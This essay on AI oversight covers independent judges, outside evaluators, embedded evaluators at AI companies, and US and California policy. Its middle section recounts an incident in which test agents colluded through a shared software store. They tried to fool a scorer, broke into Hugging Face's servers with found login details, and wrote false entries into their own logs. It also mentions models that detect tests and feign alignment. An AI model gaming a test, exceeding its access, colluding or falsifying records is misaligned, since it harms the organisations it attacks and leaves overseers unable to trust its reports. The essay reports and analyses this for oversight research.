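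Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru used a separate model to judge the transcripts, so that no model would assess its own conduct. They compared its verdicts on 200 segments with the majority view of at least three people. The people agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's accusations, but the judge found only 74 per cent of the segments they considered corrupt, even though it had no part in the events. Some of the segments it missed were probably hard to judge, since the people agreed with one another only 82 per cent of the time.

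Separation can still help when two overseers run on the same model. If they see different evidence, they may reach different conclusions, and in the bribery models this made it harder to bribe them into silence. But designers then have to give the overseers different evidence as well as place them in separate institutions.

### Must the judge be outside the system?

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that oversight is adequate only if the body that judges an AI system is separate from it. Sawaf says an AI company that designs, runs and assesses its own safeguards is not really governing its system, just as a football team cannot referee its own match, however fair its players are. If a system checks its own behaviour, a drift in its values can also affect its checks.

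Sawaf holds that this would be true even if the internal checks caught every harmful output, because outsiders could not verify that they had. But outsiders could repeat a random sample of the checks, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. This still requires a separate judge, but only to test the internal checks, not to replace them. Sawaf's argument for independent verification is therefore stronger than the argument for moving all judgement outside.

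Sawaf proposes a separate layer between the AI system and its users. It would receive every request before the system did and every response or action before it took effect. The company running the system would not be allowed to build, host or maintain this layer. The layer would be accountable to another authority and apply rules set by governments, and its decisions would be open to inspection. Sawaf does not test the design empirically and treats testing as a separate research task.

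This layer would be only partly separate from the AI system it oversees, because it would have a different operator but could still use the same underlying model. Sawaf also says that serious oversight must reach the reasoning inside a system, but this layer would have access only to the system's inputs and outputs.

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. In these agencies, separate units or individuals handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and can veto projects.

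These units usually get involved only at specific points, such as when a project starts, uses a new kind of data or adds a feature. They rarely keep watching a system once they have approved it. Schmitz and colleagues argue that this will not work for agents, which act so often that constantly consulting a separate unit would cost too much. They would therefore give more of the oversight to the departments that use the agents, whose staff know the work and can see what the agents are doing.

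The interviews also revealed a drawback of separation that the bribery models leave out. Officials described the relationship between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, and some teams reduced the scope of their projects before the compliance units saw them. These cuts may have removed useful features as well as risky ones. Officials who had worked in mixed teams of project and compliance staff reported more successful projects.

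This is limited evidence about whether oversight works. All six officials had taken a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and they drew largely on experience with ordinary digital projects. People who run projects may also prefer an overseer who causes less delay. A smoother relationship could mean that the overseer understands the project better or has become too accommodating.

Schmitz and colleagues worry that staff who work with agents every day may let the agents influence their judgement, so they would keep some separate oversight at the centre. Specialist units could still test agents before deployment and audit them occasionally. Sawaf also thinks that occasional review is too slow for AI systems and wants the outside layer to work continuously. Both sides want constant oversight but disagree about who should provide it.

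An automated outside layer could keep up with an agent's actions, but it might be unable to assess whether a particular decision on housing or benefits was sensible. A department's own staff are more likely to know, but they have an interest in making the agent look successful. In one possible compromise, which neither paper tests, the department would supervise routine decisions while the agent's logs went directly to a separate unit, which would review a random sample.

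### When the overseen are much more capable

All these arrangements require an overseer who can recognise bad conduct. Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that theories of government have always taken this ability for granted, because governors and governed have had roughly similar minds. If an AI system became far more capable than the people overseeing it, checks that now work separately could all fail at the same time.

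Central banks show how the separate checks work today. Legislators may not follow every step of a bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If one check is weak, the others remain. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable system, people could not understand its reasoning, evaluate its answers or be sure that it could not escape a penalty. More human committees would not help much, since they would all lack the same ability. In terms of the formula above, their misses would be highly correlated even if they had different superiors and funding.

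Rost considers a single hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited role in government, not the agents of 2026. Rost accepts that several systems with different goals could check one another and that this might change some of the conclusions. But if people needed AI overseers to understand the AI systems being watched, they would still have to decide whether to trust the overseers. AgentCity ends its chain of oversight with human adjudicators, who would face this difficulty if the agents became much more capable.

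In a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost looks for early signs of this strain in six existing arrangements, including risk scores in American criminal sentencing, the voluntary safety commitments of leading AI companies and, as an analogy, nuclear inspection. He rates each on six qualities, among them whether people can hold it accountable, correct it and challenge its decisions.

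Rost finds that the reason for secrecy changes as systems become more capable. The company behind one sentencing tool keeps its method secret, but an ordinary statistician could assess it if a court ordered disclosure. Some recent AI models can detect tests and change their behaviour, so access to their inner workings does not by itself show how they will act elsewhere.

Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses. He points out that the most capable systems in the sample have some of the weakest oversight, because companies chose voluntary commitments. The ratings therefore cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of poor institutional design. In one comparison, design seems to have mattered more. Rost rates accountability as strong for the American medical device regulator but as strained for sentencing tools, even though the sentencing tools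 are simpler and easier to understand.

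## Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies do most of the safety testing on their own models. Outsiders test them too, but largely on terms the companies set. In 2026 the two sides began to renegotiate these terms, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked real organisations during tests. One of the incidents began at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate what its agents had done.

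### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On 8 July one agent began using the store as a message board.

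Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened next. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents hoped to learn there how the scorer worked. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the next day they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

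The agents also found a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. About 7 per cent of the records that the investigators examined contained such false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though subtler ones would have been harder to spot. A cryptographic fingerprint like AgentCity's would reveal later changes to a log, but not an entry that was false from the start.

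### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its own inquiry, and drew on the METR and Redwood assessment in its analysis.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

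OpenAI also chose the period the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents behaved during the attack, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data in their second draft, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records, some of which they already had. It had found these with a simple search for agents that had visited the message board. In total they spent six days on site and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

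To test whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to a recorded action. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the records, but if it had left out an important group of agents, the investigators would probably have found messages they could not trace.

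The evaluators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators could describe the terms of the agreement in outline. They opened the report by stating that, apart from the cuts they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether the investigators thought the cuts mattered, but can't check that judgment themselves.

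### Independent of OpenAI's money but not of its goodwill

METR does not accept payment for such assessments, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. Many of the records were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the investigators had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the records and report back.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had. The investigators were institutionally separate from OpenAI, yet their analysis depended on one of the models under investigation. Using a competitor's model would have avoided this, but OpenAI might not have let that model process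 confidential records.

METR also depends on good relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident. They were unusually open about this, writing that it affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

METR's refusal of payment removed one reason to please OpenAI but left another, its need for access. A company that can decide whether to invite an evaluator back can reward silence without mentioning a deal. Evaluators told California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

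Evaluators who test a model before release have similarly little bargaining power. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, agreed with OpenAI to test a model called Astra in five business days. It reduced the scope of its work to fit, then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio publicly disclosed all this under the same standard.

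### The promise of embedded evaluators

The investigation at OpenAI was a one-off visit. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each leading AI company give a team of outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

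Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic announced on 18 September that it had chosen the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

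Accenture was a questionable choice for an independent evaluator because it also makes money from Anthropic's products. In 2025 the two companies agreed to promote AI to businesses together and planned to train 30,000 people on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other important AI partners to more than double in the coming year. An unfavourable evaluation could damage a product that Accenture's consultants recommend to clients.

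On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They said an evaluator should have no other significant business with leading AI companies and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture does not meet the first condition. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

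### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic and METR reached a more demanding agreement in October. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other AI companies (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

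METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. These terms are considerably better than those of the August investigation, in which OpenAI could remove anything that was not public.

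According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access.

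METR's agreement is at the highest of three levels Anthropic has created. At the lowest, evaluators examine a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is working at this level on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute. The highest level adds access similar to an employee's, and in October METR was the only evaluator that had it.

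Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that the expertise includes recognising when an evaluation has failed, for example because a model pretended to share its developer's aims. Independence includes financial independence from the company being evaluated. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including the former White House adviser David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

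Another criticism is that the team is too small. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people could not audit a leading AI company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave other things unreviewed. He also thought the comparison with banks counted against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners whose members rotate. METR's team might still find a serious problem, but failing to find one would not show that there was none.

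The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies for their promises but later judged that neither had fully delivered employee-like access, because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. That judgment depends partly on how "employee-like" is defined, since ordinary employees may not see everything either. Anthropic had also announced its exclusions. But excluding architecture withholds information that could be relevant to a model's risks, and Anthropic decides when to make an exception.

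### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
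3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluator, and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn these steps into law.

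The fourth layer lets an evaluator report to a board committee as well as to the managers whose work it has assessed. The committee can demand changes that an outsider cannot. But directors also answer for the company's commercial success, and the four layers do not require anyone to publish the evaluator's findings. A company could therefore meet its obligations under the accord while the public learned nothing about a serious problem.

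The table compares the accord with the agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, with free use of models from OpenAI | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI can remove anything not public | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic |
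| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture has more limited rights than METR | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Each company | Not specified | Each company | No duty to publish | Each company |

The arrangements differ most in who pays and who controls publication. In all of them, the company chooses its evaluator, decides what to show it, and makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Evaluators influence the company mainly by publishing findings that make a release embarrassing or alarm regulators and customers.

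### What the law requires

Some evaluators want a legal right to do their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies had "all the bargaining power" and that only a law requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they should be would change this. No such law existed in the autumn of 2026. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

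California has begun by regulating evaluators. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to have embedded evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit. The laws may help keep out unqualified evaluators, but neither gives qualified ones access to a company that refuses them.

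The Decoder groups the Illinois bill SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. By June, Amodei thought transparency was not enough. He called for qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. None of the arrangements in the table gives anyone outside the company that power.

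Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing when it approved the 737 MAX, which makes the comparison less reassuring than he may have intended. An AI agency with few experts of its own could easily become just as reliant on the companies it oversees.

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would add testing requirements to federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called in September for a committee vote on it. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that federal legislation require embedded evaluators as well as risk assessments, testing and auditing, and that it limit how fast AI systems can take over their own development.

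A legal requirement might also make audits worse in one respect. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. The assessor may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. This concern is reasonable for companies that would have cooperated anyway, but a voluntary system cannot make a company accept an audit if it refuses.

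### Should developers choose a licensed verifier?

Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance non-profit Fathom, wants the government to set the level of safety AI developers must achieve and license independent private companies to verify it. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that obtained a certificate from one of these verifiers would receive partial protection from lawsuits. The government could withdraw a verifier's licence if the systems it certified failed to meet the standards. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023 and have since updated it.

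The argument for this system is that officials are better at deciding which outcomes are acceptable than at inventing tests for a technology that changes every few months. Several verifiers could compete to develop those tests. Freedman also hopes to keep technical findings separate from political decisions about what to do with them.

Scholl argues that the verifiers would compete to be quick and cheap instead. Since the developer chooses and pays the verifier, one that demands more than the minimum will lose clients to one that doesn't. The threat of losing a licence may be too weak to prevent this, because a verifier could earn fees for years before a failure came to light, and the fine might then be small. The accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid $745,000. Large accounting firms can also be fairly confident that governments will not close them down, because so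 few are left.

Scholl adds that customers may not push verifiers to be strict either. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire would destroy their own property, but someone buying an AI service may prefer a lenient verifier if it allows more useful features and other people would suffer most of the harm. Scholl also thinks Fathom's version is weaker in one respect than Hadfield and Clark's, which would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer. A verifier under Fathom's plan could threaten little except to drop the developer, and it would then lose a client.

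In Gujarat, the threat of losing a certificate did not keep pollution auditors honest, which supports Scholl. The experiment there also suggests a partial remedy, in which the government would assign verifiers and hire other experts to repeat a random sample of their tests. This could work for claims that can be checked quickly, such as whether a safeguard blocks certain requests. A prediction that a model will behave well after release would be much harder to check.

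The offer of legal protection creates another difficulty, because a lenient certificate becomes more valuable to a developer if it makes the developer harder to sue. Amodei has since taken the opposite position on liability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

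### Pooling the money

A year before Anthropic hired Accenture, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a fund that would select and pay evaluators on behalf of the whole industry. Leading AI companies would contribute in proportion to their investment in general-purpose AI. At the suggested rate of 0.05 per cent of capital spending, a company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators could work with one company only for a set period.

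The fund would prevent a company from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work. It could also support small organisations that now depend on one or two clients or on unpredictable donations. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, favours a pool that governments would also pay into. She compares AI companies paying their evaluators to the system that let bond issuers shop for good ratings before 2008.

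The amounts in Koivula and Tlaie's plan look modest by 2026 standards. Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in building up embedded evaluation, several times what the largest contributor would pay under the plan. If companies could keep hiring their own evaluators, the fund's evaluators might become a small, less privileged group alongside them.

Whoever controls the fund would also become a target for influence. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the first contributors together, and they would take advice from companies and civil society. Companies could then try to shape the rules on who qualifies as an evaluator, even if they could not choose one directly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. A single fund would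 need some protection against company influence, such as a governing board on which the companies are a minority.

The fund also leaves a company free to turn an evaluator away. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests how much this matters, since METR worried about its relationship with the companies even though it had no fee to lose. An evaluator with independent funding and a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry. Koivula and Tlaie partly anticipate the problem by asking for sufficient access, a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

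### Working inside the company

There is a good technical reason to embed evaluators. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a few days of tests before release can be misleading. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and ask employees what went wrong in ordinary use. Testing the finished model also cannot show whether a company follows its stated procedures, which Amodei expects embedded evaluators to check, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

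The Hugging Face investigation shows how much difference extra time on site can make. The investigators initially thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, meant a stage of a large joint project. They learned only during their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agent had organised hundreds of others, so the mistake had hidden one of the most important participants. Wijk and colleagues say both return visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

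But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to trust them too much, as some resident bank examiners did. They may also hope to work for the company later, or still own shares in it if they once worked there. Koivula and Tlaie list both among the threats to independence. Rotating evaluators would keep them from becoming too attached, but a team of six would lose much of its knowledge with each replacement.

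Some precautions against leaks could make it harder to detect when evaluators have grown too close to a company. METR's embedded team keeps its work from METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets and may have helped METR obtain such broad access. But it also prevents the people best placed to notice if the team had become too accommodating from reviewing what it saw. Central committees review bank examiners' work for this problem, though imperfectly.

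A second embedded team could provide the missing check. The researchers who signed the September letter recommended that companies admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff. Anthropic says it will work with several evaluators, and its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). But evaluators with less access than METR could not tell whether METR had overlooked something in material they were not allowed to see.
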